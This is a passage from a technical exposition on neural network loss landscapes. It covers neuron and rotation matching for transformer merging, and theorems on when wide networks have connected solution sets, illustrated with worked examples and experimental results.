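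The third feature is the set of axes along which the network writes its residual stream. Before each layer reads the stream, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the vector by its overall size, which rotation does not change. One can therefore rotate everything the layers write to the stream, undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, and leave the function unchanged. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean, but the same rotations work once one moves that subtraction and the learned scaling into the neighbouring weight matrices.

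Weight matching finds the best rotation with an explicit formula and orders the heads and neurons by solving assignment problems. Theus and colleagues then use a further step called learned matching, in which they repeatedly pick a point near the middle of the line, compute the loss there, and adjust the alignment to reduce it. No adjustment changes B's function, so this training only selects which equivalent copy of B the line ends at.

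The barrier between two small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 was 1.69 without matching, 0.36 after weight matching and zero after learned matching. When Theus and colleagues restricted the residual stream to permutations instead of rotations, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45. Learned matching kept almost the same order of heads and neurons as weight matching, and improved on it mainly by refining the rotation. It also needed weight matching as a starting point, without which a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data. With it, the barrier on test data vanished within one or two passes.

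### From small transformers to billions of parameters

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied learned matching to public models. Most of their language-model pairs come from the Pythia family, with one model trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection without duplicates. They kept the order of heads and neurons found by weight matching, but learned the rotations, the overall scale of the residual stream and the invertible matrices inside each head. They also transformed both networks instead of only one. The table gives the barriers from both studies, with a dash where no value was reported.

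| Networks and test data | Study | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, BookCorpus | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, WikiText | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
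| Pythia, 6.9 billion, WikiText | Li and Shen | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion, WikiText | Li and Shen | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Li and Shen found small barriers for the Pythia models, measured on text from WikiText, the same source they used to train the alignment. For the largest Pythia pair, the original models had a test perplexity of about 13. Perplexity fell to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line and rose to 15.7 at the midpoint. The alignment apparently adapted the networks between the ends to WikiText, as well as bringing the two models together. The barrier is 0.18 when measured from the original models, but the loss rises by 0.48 when measured from the better networks near the ends.

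The gap is larger on other tests. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was 83.9% accurate. The merged model was 64.4% accurate with matching and 35.5% without it. The merged vision model's accuracy fell to 69.4% at the worst measured point, while the originals had 83% and 86%. Li and Shen's alignment therefore removes most of the barrier for these models, but averaging still lowers their accuracy.

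Transforming both networks instead of just one reduced the barrier for the 160-million-parameter Pythia pair from 0.27 to 0.18. Yet Li and Shen prove that a single transformation of one network can produce the same result as any pair of transformations. The one-sided search could therefore have found the better alignment but did not, so at least some of the barrier that remains after matching can come from the search itself.

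### Why another study found no connection

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. They reset some of the weights in transformers to new random values, trained only those weights, and then matched pairs of the resulting networks. The networks were linearly connected when only the first attention layer, or all the attention layers, had been reset. When the whole model had been reset, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or three large text datasets, including WikiText-103, even after trying many head orders and random seeds.

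The frozen weights probably explain much of the difference between the two settings. If two networks share most of their layers, those layers fix the axes of the residual stream and the order of most of the neurons, which leaves little to match. A full reset removes these shared reference points. Two runs that share only the early part of their training can also be linearly connected without matching.

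Tran and colleagues' matching method is also weaker than Li and Shen's. It uses only the weights, not the loss along the line, and it aligns heads, their internal matrices and the feed-forward neurons but does not rotate the residual stream. Tran and colleagues regard connectivity that depends on rewriting layer normalisation as a variant of the usual kind. Their failure on large datasets is consistent with Li and Shen's experiments, where weight matching alone left the barriers of ViT-Large and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia pair slightly higher than before. On large models, matching by weights alone fails, while training the alignment on the loss removes most of the barrier but rarely all of it.

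Architecture also limits which symmetries are available. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran and colleagues prove that this rules out most of the invertible matrices that one could otherwise insert between queries and keys. The remaining ones rotate and rescale the coordinates two at a time. A method that ignores this restriction would change the network's function.

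Model size does not fully explain the differences in barrier height, since Pythia and OLMo models of similar size ended with barriers of 0.18 and 1.53. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation may also matter, but their experiments do not separate these factors.

### One order for many networks

All the experiments so far match networks in pairs, which isn't enough to show that several networks lie in a single basin. Suppose we reorder the neurons of B to match A, and then those of C to match A. The loss may stay low on the straight lines from A to the reordered B and C, while the line between B and C crosses a barrier, just as two tips of a star can both be visible from its centre but not from each other.

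Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish weak from strong linear connectivity. In the weak version, each pair of networks can be connected by a permutation, which may differ from pair to pair. The strong version requires each network to have one permutation that connects it to all the others at once. They argue that the existing evidence supported only the weak version. The strong version is more useful because averaging many networks requires a single neuron order that suits them all.

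Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for a claim between weak and strong connectivity. A single permutation can align two whole training runs, so that the barrier between the networks is low at each matching step. A single permutation can also align two sequences of networks produced by gradually removing weights. When the researchers interpolated among three networks at once, the barriers shrank as width increased. This is the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible under some conditions, but it covers only three networks at a time, far fewer than all the solutions that SGD can reach.

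Learned matching may make the strong version harder to achieve, because an alignment trained on one line may suit only that line. Theus and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, who argue that weight matching transfers to other networks better than matching trained on the loss.

### What remains of the single basin

The conjecture holds up best for pairs of very wide image classifiers. For transformers, it requires a broader set of symmetries than permutations, and at the scale of modern language models a barrier usually remains. Nobody has refuted the conjecture at that scale. Tran and colleagues point out that refuting it would require a complete list of the network's symmetries and a way to prove that no better alignment exists, and researchers have neither for full-sized models.

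Even a perfect match would leave open whether the two original networks are connected, because a straight low-loss line from A to a reordered B reaches a copy of B rather than B itself. This hardly matters for rotations. One can rotate the residual stream gradually without changing the function, so B can move to its rotated copy at constant loss, unless the alignment also involves a reflection. A permutation, however, jumps from one order to another. Whether a continuous low-loss path can make the same exchange depends on how much spare capacity the network has, and in narrow networks some components of the solution set stay separate whichever order one chooses.

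## Why very wide networks have one connected solution set

As in the exclusive-or network, a third neuron lets us swap the two neurons of the |x| network, here without changing the output. Let the three input weights be 1, −1 and 0, and the output weights 1, 1 and 0. The third neuron contributes nothing while its output weight is zero, so we can move its input weight to 1, which makes it a copy of the first. We then lower the first neuron's output weight from 1 to 0 and raise the third's from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The two neurons respond identically to every x, and their output weights always sum to 1, so the output stays at |x|. The first neuron is now spare, and two more moves of the same kind complete the swap. Ito and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Simsek and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that one extra neuron per layer turns discrete minima into a single connected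 set.

Spare neurons also make it possible to reach a solution that computes a different function. Suppose that solutions A and B of a two-layer network each use at most half of the neurons, and that they use different ones. Starting from A, we set the input weights of the idle half to B's values, which does not affect the output. We then move all the output weights in a straight line from A's values to B's. A fraction t of the way along, the output is

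(1 − t)·f_A(x) + t·f_B(x)

If A and B both fit the training data exactly, so does every such mixture of their outputs. Otherwise, the mixture's loss is at most the larger of their two losses, provided that the loss is a convex function of the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Convex means that the loss of a mixture is at most the same mixture of the losses. Once the output comes entirely from B's neurons, A's neurons no longer affect it, so their incoming weights can change to whatever values B requires. The connectivity theorems differ mainly in where the spare neurons come from.

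### Merging near-duplicate neurons

Freeman and Bruna constructed low-loss paths between two solutions, A and B, of a wide two-layer ReLU network. Their theorem uses squared error, measured over the whole data distribution instead of a training set. It limits the length of each neuron's input weights to at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights. If the layer is wide enough, many neurons must have nearly the same input weights, so merging them changes the output only a little. The path from A merges these neurons, builds the best small network that fits in the freed neurons, and shifts the output to it. The same procedure starting from B leads to the same small network, so the two paths meet.

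The loss may have to rise along this path, but by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/d), where m is the width and d is the number of entries in each input. Halving this bound requires multiplying the width by 2^d, which is about 10²³⁶ for the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in MNIST. The theorem therefore explains why widening a network helps, but not why networks of ordinary width have connected solution sets.

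*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) extends the argument to convex losses with bounded slope, which include binary cross-entropy but not squared error. The proof first uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU to stretch each active neuron's input weights to length 1, which shrinks its output weight and so lowers the penalty. The input weights then lie on the surface of a ball, which has one dimension fewer than its interior, and the bound at a fixed loss level improves to m^(−1/(d−1)). This is still too weak to be useful for images. In small numerical tests, though, Baturin certified an excess loss of at most 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ for all 720 pairs of trained networks with 16 or more neurons, so the worst-case rate can be very pessimistic.

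### Counting training examples

Spare neurons are easier to find on a finite training set. With N training examples, a neuron affects the training loss only through its list of N responses, one per example. At most N such lists can be linearly independent, so in a layer with more than N neurons, at least one neuron's responses are a weighted sum of the others'.

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna state this more generally in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018). They define the upper intrinsic dimension as the dimension of the space spanned by all the functions a single hidden neuron can compute on the data. This dimension is at most N for N training examples. For inputs from a continuous distribution, it is finite if the activation function is a polynomial and infinite otherwise.

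Venturi and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with a convex loss has no spurious valleys if its width is at least this dimension. A spurious valley is a component of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum, so without one, there is a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. For ReLU networks of any width, some data distribution produces arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. But Venturi and colleagues also show that for typical data, a randomly initialised network can usually descend to a loss close to the best possible, with a gap roughly proportional to 1/m.

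A network can have no spurious valleys and still have disconnected perfect solutions. With the one-unit loss (aw − 1)², one can descend to zero from anywhere, but the solutions form two separate branches. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, credits Venturi and colleagues with showing that a width of more than twice the intrinsic dimension is enough to connect every sublevel set of a two-layer network with squared error. Nguyen's theorem extends the result to deeper networks and other convex losses, if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons. A layer of that size has room for N independent neurons from each of two solutions at once.

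### The proof for N + 1 neurons

Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the requirement from 2N to N + 1 by replacing the neurons one at a time. The theorem applies to fully connected networks whose hidden neurons have biases (adjustable numbers added before the activation function), under these conditions:

- The training inputs are all different, and the loss is convex in the network's outputs.
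- The first hidden layer has at least N + 1 neurons. From the second hidden layer to the output, each layer is strictly narrower than the one before.
- The activation function σ is strictly monotonic and takes every real value.
- σ(x) is not a finite weighted sum of shifted copies σ(x − a₁), σ(x − a₂) and so on, with different non-zero shifts.

Every sublevel set of the training loss is then connected. With squared error, this includes the zero-loss set.

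In the proof, the first hidden layer's responses form a table with one row per training example and one column per neuron. The aim is to change A until its first layer matches B's, without changing A's outputs on the training data.

1. **Make the features full rank.** If A has fewer than N independent columns, some column is a weighted sum of the others. For example, with two training examples, let three neurons have columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3). The third column is twice the first plus three times the second. If the third neuron's output weight is a₃, we can add 2a₃ to the first output weight and 3a₃ to the second while lowering a₃ to zero, and the predictions stay the same. The freed neuron can now change its input weights and bias. The last condition in the list ensures that some choice gives a column independent of those already in use. Repeat this until there are N independent columns,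 do the same for B, and number the neurons so that B's first N columns are independent.

2. **Free a redundant neuron.** Suppose neurons 1 to k − 1 of A already match those of B. Because A has more than N neurons, some column is a weighted sum of the columns before it. The first such column is never among B's first N, which are independent, so one can always find a redundant neuron at position k or later. Transfer its output weight to the earlier neurons, as in step 1.

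3. **Copy the target neuron.** Give the freed neuron the same input weights and bias as A's neuron k, then shift neuron k's output weight to the copy. Neuron k is now idle. (If neuron k was itself the redundant one, it is idle already.)

4. **Replace it.** Move neuron k's input weights and bias in a straight line to those of B's neuron k, and return to step 2 for the next neuron.

At the end, the two first layers are identical, and the loss has not changed along the way. In a two-layer network, only the output weights still differ. Each point on the straight line between them gives a weighted average of the two sets of predictions. Because the loss is convex in the predictions, it never exceeds the larger of the two original losses.

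A deeper network needs one more argument, which Nguyen takes from the 2019 paper. The outputs of the shared first layer serve as new training data for the rest of the network, and these data are linearly independent. The later layers can therefore move to B's values while the weights just after the wide layer adjust to keep the predictions constant. Calculating this adjustment means working backwards from the output, and the proof uses the strict monotonicity of the activation function to undo it and the decreasing widths to undo the weight matrices. The decreasing widths also make these matrices rectangular. As with the linear networks, full-rank rectangular matrices form a single component, whereas full-rank square ones form two.

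ReLU satisfies the condition on shifted copies, as does every continuous function made of two or more different linear pieces. But ReLU is flat below zero, so it isn't strictly monotonic, and it never takes negative values. This doesn't matter in a two-layer network, because no step of the proof inverts the activation function. The bound of N + 1 therefore holds for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, even though the theorem lists the monotonicity condition for all depths. For deeper networks, the theorem requires an activation such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero. Nguyen's 2019 paper has a separate theorem for deeper networks with plain ReLU, which requires 2N neurons in every hidden layer.

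| Network | Sufficient width | For CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU | N + 1 | 50,001 |
| Deeper, leaky ReLU | N + 1 in the first hidden layer, then strictly decreasing | 50,001 |
| Deeper, ReLU | 2N in every hidden layer | 100,000 |

For two-layer networks, N + 1 cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because N neurons can leave the perfect solutions disconnected. But networks used in practice are much narrower. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a fully connected layer of 50,001 neurons has about 154 million weights, and each additional image would require another neuron. At that width, the output layer alone can fit any targets by solving a system of linear equations. The theorem therefore does not depend on the task, and Venturi and colleagues point out the same weakness in their result for width N. The theorem also allows weights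 of any size, whereas weight decay limits them. Even on a connected sublevel set, gradient descent can keep moving outwards forever while the loss approaches a value above the minimum, as Nguyen shows with an example.

### Solutions that survive the loss of half their neurons

Training may find only a small part of the solution set, and the solutions it finds may have spare neurons even in much narrower networks. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) show that for every width, some data set has disconnected perfect solutions. They therefore connect only solutions with a certain property.

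The property is called dropout stability, after a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. A two-layer network is ε-dropout stable if switching off some set of at least half its hidden neurons, and rescaling the outputs of the rest by a common factor, raises the loss by at most ε. Only one such set needs to exist, and the network need not have been trained with dropout. In a deeper network, the condition must hold for each hidden layer together with all the hidden layers above it.

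For two layers, the path from A to B is close to the one at the start of this chapter of the argument: first switch off the half of A that it can do without, by moving the output weights in a straight line to those of the rescaled remaining half. Because the loss is convex in the output weights, it stays below L(A) + ε. Then build B's surviving half in the idle neurons, shift the output to it, and use the spare neurons to put B's neurons in their proper places. Finally, restore the rest of B by the reverse of the first step. The loss never exceeds

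max{L(A), L(B)} + ε

In deeper networks, Kuditipudi and colleagues thin out the last hidden layer first and work back toward the input. The unused halves of the layers already thinned hold a temporary copy of the remaining subnetwork, which produces the output while the original changes. The number of straight segments in the path grows in proportion to the depth. Unless ε is zero, such a path connects two zero-loss solutions only within a sublevel set that allows slightly more than zero loss.

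A stronger property, noise stability, gives a path of only ten segments. It requires that small disturbances in one layer have little effect on later ones. The bound on the rise in loss shrinks as one over the square root of the narrowest hidden layer's width, if the other measures of stability stay fixed. A path can also be built when fewer than half of the neurons can be removed. If a narrow network can do the task, A and B only need enough idle neurons to hold it. The path can then shift the output from A's neurons to the narrow network's, and from those to B's.

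On MNIST, Kuditipudi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three hidden layers of 32 filters each. A filter responds to a small pattern anywhere in an image and counts as one neuron here. The networks were fairly dropout stable though they were trained without dropout, and removing a fifth of the filters freed enough of them to fit a narrow network that also had low loss. They also connected two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed fairly low along the path they constructed, whereas on the straight line between the two networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

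### When SGD produces such solutions

Dropout stability is an assumption about trained networks, but Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019) prove in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that SGD produces dropout-stable networks under certain conditions. They consider two-layer networks whose output is the average of the neurons' contributions. SGD minimizes the squared error in this setting, taking small steps and using each training example only once.

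As the width grows and the steps shrink, the trained neurons behave like independent random draws from a common distribution. The output is then a sample average, and switching off neurons merely makes the sample smaller. If k neurons remain, the loss changes by at most an amount proportional to √(log k / k), plus a term that vanishes with the step size. The number of neurons in the original network hardly matters. With k equal to half the width, this leads to a path of seven segments between two SGD solutions, along which the loss rises by at most an amount proportional to

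√(log m / m)

again apart from the step-size term. The two runs can have different initial distributions, different samples of the data and different lengths.

For networks with at least four layers, the bound becomes √((d + log m)/m), so the width m must be large compared with the input dimension d, but need not be exponentially large as in Freeman and Bruna's result. The proof for these networks keeps the first and last layers fixed at their random initial values. For two layers with a bounded activation function, the constant in front of the bound grows exponentially with the cube of the training time, measured as the number of steps times the step size. The theorem therefore shows how the barrier shrinks with width, but gives little indication of its height after long training.

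Shevchenko and Mondelli measured the effect in ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, which the theorems do not strictly cover. With 3,200 neurons per hidden layer, removing half of them raised the test error from below 2% to about 3% on MNIST, and from below 14% to below 16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks received features from a pretrained VGG-16 instead of raw pixels. With 12,800 neurons per layer, removing half raised the error by 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on MNIST and by 3.6 points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10.

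A path of roughly constant error also connected two solutions with 3,200 neurons per layer. Their weights had visibly different distributions, one with two peaks and the other with one, so no reordering of neurons could turn one solution into the other.

### Retraining the half that remains

Networks of more ordinary size often fail the dropout test. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, relax the test by letting the surviving neurons feed into newly trained weights. For each layer, they keep at least half the neurons and train a new subnetwork from these neurons to the output, using only the idle neurons of the layers above. They also train one such subnetwork directly on the raw inputs.

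The path changes little. While the idle neurons have no effect on the output, one can give them the retrained weights and then shift the output to them. The loss along the path exceeds the highest loss among the two original networks and the retrained subnetworks by at most an arbitrarily small amount. The retraining condition is never harder to meet than dropout stability, because rescaling the old weights is one allowed form of retraining.

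It also links connectivity to the number of examples that a network can memorise. If the features in the lower layers are sufficiently varied, and removing some neurons from the last hidden layer barely raises the loss, then on the order of √N neurons in each of the last two hidden layers are enough for connectivity, where N is the number of training examples. The constants are not small, however. For 50,000 images in ten classes, √N is about 224, but the exact condition requires nearly 2,900 neurons in each of these layers if they are equally wide, which is still far fewer than N + 1 = 50,001.

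At the other extreme, networks need almost no extra width if flat boundaries can separate the classes at every layer, including the raw inputs, even after removing as many neurons from each layer as there are classes. It is then enough for each layer to have twice as many neurons as there are classes.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two conditions on networks trained by SGD without dropout. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, rescaling the remaining neurons gave a path with high loss, even though they chose the best of 200 random halves of the neurons in each layer. Retraining the subnetworks kept the loss close to zero along the path. The difference came mostly from the first few layers, where removing neurons does more harm unless the layers above can be adjusted.

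In networks with two hidden layers of equal width, retraining brought the bound close to zero at about 200 neurons per layer for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. Dropout stability required about 2,000 neurons per layer on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the networks were still far from stable at 3,000. The theorem that connects all solutions of such ReLU networks requires 120,000 neurons per layer for MNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10. The gap is partly because the measurements cover only the solutions that SGD found, while the theorem covers all of them. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether more than two hidden layers with on the order of √N neurons would be enough to connect every sublevel set.

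## How the zero-loss set splits in narrower networks

A two-layer network with more hidden neurons than training examples always has a redundant neuron, which Nguyen's proof uses to connect all the zero-loss solutions. A narrower network may have no redundant neuron, and its zero-loss set can then split in two ways. First, a network may lie in a different component from a copy of itself with the neurons reordered. Matching the order of the neurons removes this separation. Second, two networks may fit the data so differently that they stay in separate components however their neurons are ordered.

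### When two neurons cannot trade places

Nguyen uses the sign of a determinant to prove that reorderings can be disconnected. Let F be the matrix of the m hidden neurons' responses, with one row per training example and one column per neuron, and let V be the matrix of output weights, with one row per neuron. A perfect fit means FV = Y, where each row of Y is the target vector of one example. Suppose that m of the target vectors are linearly independent, and keep only those m rows of F and Y, so that F is square. If the determinant of F were zero, one of its rows would be a weighted sum of the others, and multiplying by V would make one target vector the same weighted sum of the others. This would contradict their independence, so the determinant is non-zero at every perfect fit.

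Swapping two neurons swaps two columns of F, which reverses the sign of its determinant. Therefore, no continuous zero-loss path connects the original network to the swapped one, as in Freeman and Bruna's two-neuron example.

For example, let the inputs be 1 and −1, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two ReLU neurons with input weights 1 and −1 fit these targets if each passes its response only to its own output. Any path that swaps the neurons passes through a point where the determinant of F is zero. At that point the two rows of F are proportional, so both predictions lie on a single line through the origin. Because the two targets are at right angles, the total squared error is at least 1 for any such line. The barrier is therefore at least half the error of a network that always outputs zero.

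The argument requires m independent target vectors, so the network must have at least m outputs. With ten outputs, it covers at most ten hidden neurons, and those ten would have to fit every training example exactly. It does not apply to swaps in a network with a single output. It also leaves some reorderings undecided, because cycling three neurons amounts to two swaps and leaves the sign unchanged. The result does show that N + 1 neurons cannot be reduced to N in the general theorem, but only for data with at least N outputs.

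The zero-loss set of the linear networks that Zhao and colleagues study has 2^(l−1) components for a similar reason. The first l−1 of the l weight matrices can be any invertible matrices, and the data then determine the last one. Each of these l−1 matrices doubles the number of components, because its determinant can be positive or negative. Zhao and colleagues derive this count from a symmetry. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the function unchanged, and such changes turn any perfect solution into any other. More generally, if a continuous symmetry group generates the whole solution set from one solution, the set has at most as many components as the group.

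A linear network with ten layers of width 100 has 100,000 weights. The data impose only 10,000 constraints, yet the zero-loss set has 512 components. For any two solutions, some reordering of the hidden neurons moves one into the same component as the other. This works because swapping two neurons multiplies a weight matrix by a matrix with determinant −1. At width one there are no neurons to swap, so reordering cannot move a solution from one branch of aw = 1 to the other.

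Architecture can also change the number of components. With three layers of one neuron each, the zero-loss condition for a single example with input and target 1 is w₃w₂w₁ = 1. Any non-zero w₁ and w₂ are allowed, so the set has four components, one for each quadrant of the (w₁, w₂) plane. If a skip connection adds a multiple ε of the input to the output of the second layer, the condition becomes w₃(w₂w₁ + ε) = 1, which excludes only the hyperbola w₂w₁ = −ε. The hyperbola divides the plane into three regions, so the set has three components. Zhao and colleagues prove this reduction only for layers of width one.

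### One extra neuron per layer

Adding one neuron is often enough to connect solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, start from a minimal two-layer network, which reaches zero loss but could not with any neuron removed. They assume that its solution is unique apart from neuron order, so a minimal network with r neurons has r! isolated zero-loss solutions. With r + 1 neurons, the versions of that solution form a single connected set.

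This set consists of flat pieces. On each piece, either one neuron has zero output weight and arbitrary input weights, or two neurons have the same input weights and split one output weight between them. Going from three neurons to four gives 24 pieces with an idle neuron and 36 with a duplicated one. Each of the 24 touches three of the 36, and moving between pieces can produce every ordering of the neurons, through the same exchanges as in the three-neuron |x| network. In a deeper network, one extra neuron in every hidden layer is enough to connect all the orderings.

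The theorem assumes a smooth activation function and excludes ReLU, whose rescaling symmetry adds further solutions. For some smooth activation functions, Şimşek and colleagues also prove that the connected set contains every perfect solution if the data cover all possible inputs. They trained 50 networks of ten hidden neurons to imitate a four-neuron teacher network, and all 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose contributions cancelled out.

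A connected solution set can still be hard to find. In another experiment with a four-neuron teacher, networks with 45 neurons consistently reached zero loss, but only some of those with five did. Şimşek and colleagues suggest that narrower networks are slowed by saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. When the smallest network that can reach zero loss is large, and the trained network has only a few more neurons, the pieces made up of saddles can far outnumber the pieces made up of zero-loss solutions.

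The assumption of a unique minimal solution is harder to defend when the training set is finite. A wide network may then have zero-loss solutions that cannot be made by adding idle or duplicated neurons to the minimal one.

### Two incompatible ways to fit the same data

Kuditipudi and colleagues construct such a case. They prove that for any width h, there is a data set, with targets generated by a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, for which the perfect solutions of a ReLU network with h hidden neurons and one output are disconnected. Each input has h + 2 entries, and there are two formulas for the target:

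y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

y = ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄) + … + ReLU(xₕ₊₂)

The first formula gives a solution with two active neurons, one with a negative output weight. The second gives a solution that uses all h neurons, each with a positive output weight. On any path from the second solution to the first, some output weight has to become negative. The first time an output weight reaches zero, at most h − 1 neurons affect the output, and none has a negative output weight.

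The training examples make a perfect fit impossible at that point. Examples with target 0 prevent the active neurons from using negative input weights. The entries x₁ and x₂ increase from example to example while the target stays at 1, so the active neurons cannot use them. The remaining h − 1 neurons would therefore have to handle h separate entries, and at least one neuron would have to combine two of them. Such a neuron responds differently to two groups of examples that have the same target.

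The proof depends only on the signs of the output weights, so reordering the neurons of either network cannot connect the two. The solutions can be disconnected even when the network has far more weights than examples. For h = 100, the network has 10,300 weights, and about 310 examples are enough for the construction. This doesn't contradict the N + 1 theorem, because the network still has fewer neurons than examples.

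The two-neuron solution has 98 idle neurons at this width, but the other solution has none, and a path between them has to leave both solutions. The solution that uses every neuron is also not dropout stable at zero loss, so it falls outside the class that Kuditipudi and colleagues prove to be connected. They do not show that SGD would find this solution. The height of the barrier depends on how many examples of each type the data set contains, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a barrier large enough to matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues use a different construction, in which solutions associated with AdamW and Muon lie in separate components.

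### A staircase of widths

Kim and colleagues describe more precisely how solutions join up as a two-layer ReLU network widens. They add a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

L(f(X), y) + (β/2)·Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² + aᵢ²)

Here f(X) is the list of predictions for the n training examples, and β is the strength of the penalty. For plain gradient descent, the penalty has the same effect as weight decay. It pulls the weights towards zero, so the optimal network usually has a small but nonzero training error. The theorem therefore describes the optimal solutions of the penalised problem, not the whole zero-loss set. Kim and colleagues extend the theorem to the smallest-norm networks that fit the data exactly.

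They replace the training problem with a convex one in three steps:

1. **Balance each neuron.** Among the settings of a neuron that the rescaling symmetry makes equivalent, the penalty is smallest when ‖wᵢ‖ = |aᵢ|, and it then equals β‖uᵢ‖, where uᵢ = |aᵢ|wᵢ.
2. **Fix the activation pattern.** A neuron's activation pattern is the list of training examples on which it is switched on. For a given pattern, ReLU keeps the responses to those examples and sets the others to zero, so the neuron's contribution is linear in uᵢ.
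3. **Include every pattern.** A finite data set allows only finitely many patterns. Give each pattern one vector u for positive output weights and one for negative output weights, and require each vector to produce its pattern. The predictions are now linear in these vectors, and the penalty is β times the sum of their lengths.

With a strictly convex loss such as squared error, all optimal solutions of this new problem make the same predictions on the training data. Each pattern has at most one possible direction for each sign of the output weight. Only the lengths of the vectors can vary, and they must be non-negative and produce those predictions. These conditions define a polytope, the equivalent of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions, which is connected because it is convex.

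A network with m neurons can reach only points of the polytope at which at most m lengths are non-zero. This restriction can cut the polytope into pieces. What happens depends on two widths, m* and M*, defined over the optimal solutions in which the active neurons have linearly independent responses to the training data, so that none is redundant. The smallest number of active neurons in such a solution is m*, and the largest is M*. Neither can exceed n.

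| Width m | Optimal solutions |
|---|---|
| m* | Finitely many, all isolated |
| m* + 1 or more | At least one continuous family |
| M* | At least one isolated solution, and the set is disconnected |
| M* + 1 or more | No isolated solutions, and each solution is connected to its reorderings |
| min(m* + M*, n + 1) or more | One connected set |

At width m*, the predictions fix the length of every active neuron, so no solution can vary continuously. With one more neuron, a neuron can be split into two copies that divide its contribution in any proportion. At width M*, some solution still uses every neuron and has linearly independent responses, which makes it isolated. Above M*, a neuron can be freed in every solution and used to reorder the others. If the set is still disconnected, solutions in separate components must therefore differ by more than the order of their neurons.

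At width m* + M*, every solution can be connected to the same smallest solution. Removing the redundant neurons from a given solution leaves at most M*, so the network has room for the m* neurons of the smallest solution as well. A straight line in the polytope then connects the reduced solution to the smallest one.

The bound n + 1 matches Nguyen's, but the same proof does not work here because non-zero input weights on an idle neuron raise the penalised loss. Kim and colleagues instead exchange the neurons of the two solutions by gradually changing their lengths, with at most n + 1 active at any time. They explain how to calculate m* and M*, but the procedure tests combinations of up to n candidate neurons, which quickly becomes impractical as the data set grows.

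### The staircase with two data points

Kim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the data points (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1) and a penalty of β = 0.1. Each neuron has a bias, which they also penalise. Every optimal network predicts 0.95 at both points, and its neurons can take only three forms:

| Neuron of length 1 | Output at −√3 | Output at √3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right: ReLU(√3x/2 + ½) | 0 | 2 |
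| Left: ReLU(−√3x/2 + ½) | 2 | 0 |

Let the lengths of these neurons be F, R and L. The two predictions require F + 2L = 0.95 and F + 2R = 0.95, so R = L and the polytope is a line segment. At one end, the flat neuron has length 0.95 and the others are absent. At the other end, the right and left neurons each have length 0.475 and the flat one is absent. Every point in between uses all three neurons. The ends use one and two neurons, so m* = 1 and M* = 2, and the set becomes connected at width min(1 + 2, 2 + 1) = 3.

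**Width 1.** Only the flat neuron fits, so there is one solution, which predicts 0.95 for every x.

**Width 2.** The flat neuron can split into two. If one copy's bias and output weight both equal √0.95·cos s, and the other's both equal √0.95·sin s, their outputs sum to 0.95 for every s between 0 and π/2. These solutions form one component. The right and left neurons together give another solution, and each of their two possible orders is an isolated point, so the optimal set has three components. Reordering the neurons turns one isolated point into the other, but it can't turn either into a member of the flat family, because the isolated points compute a different function. That function dips to 0.475 at x = 0 and reaches about 4.35 at x = 10.

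At width 3, the flat neuron can now shrink while the right and left neurons grow, so the network can move along the whole segment. As it does, the prediction at x = 0 falls continuously from 0.95 to 0.475, while the predictions at the two data points stay the same. The right and left neurons can also trade places by shrinking until only the flat neuron is left, then growing back in the other order.

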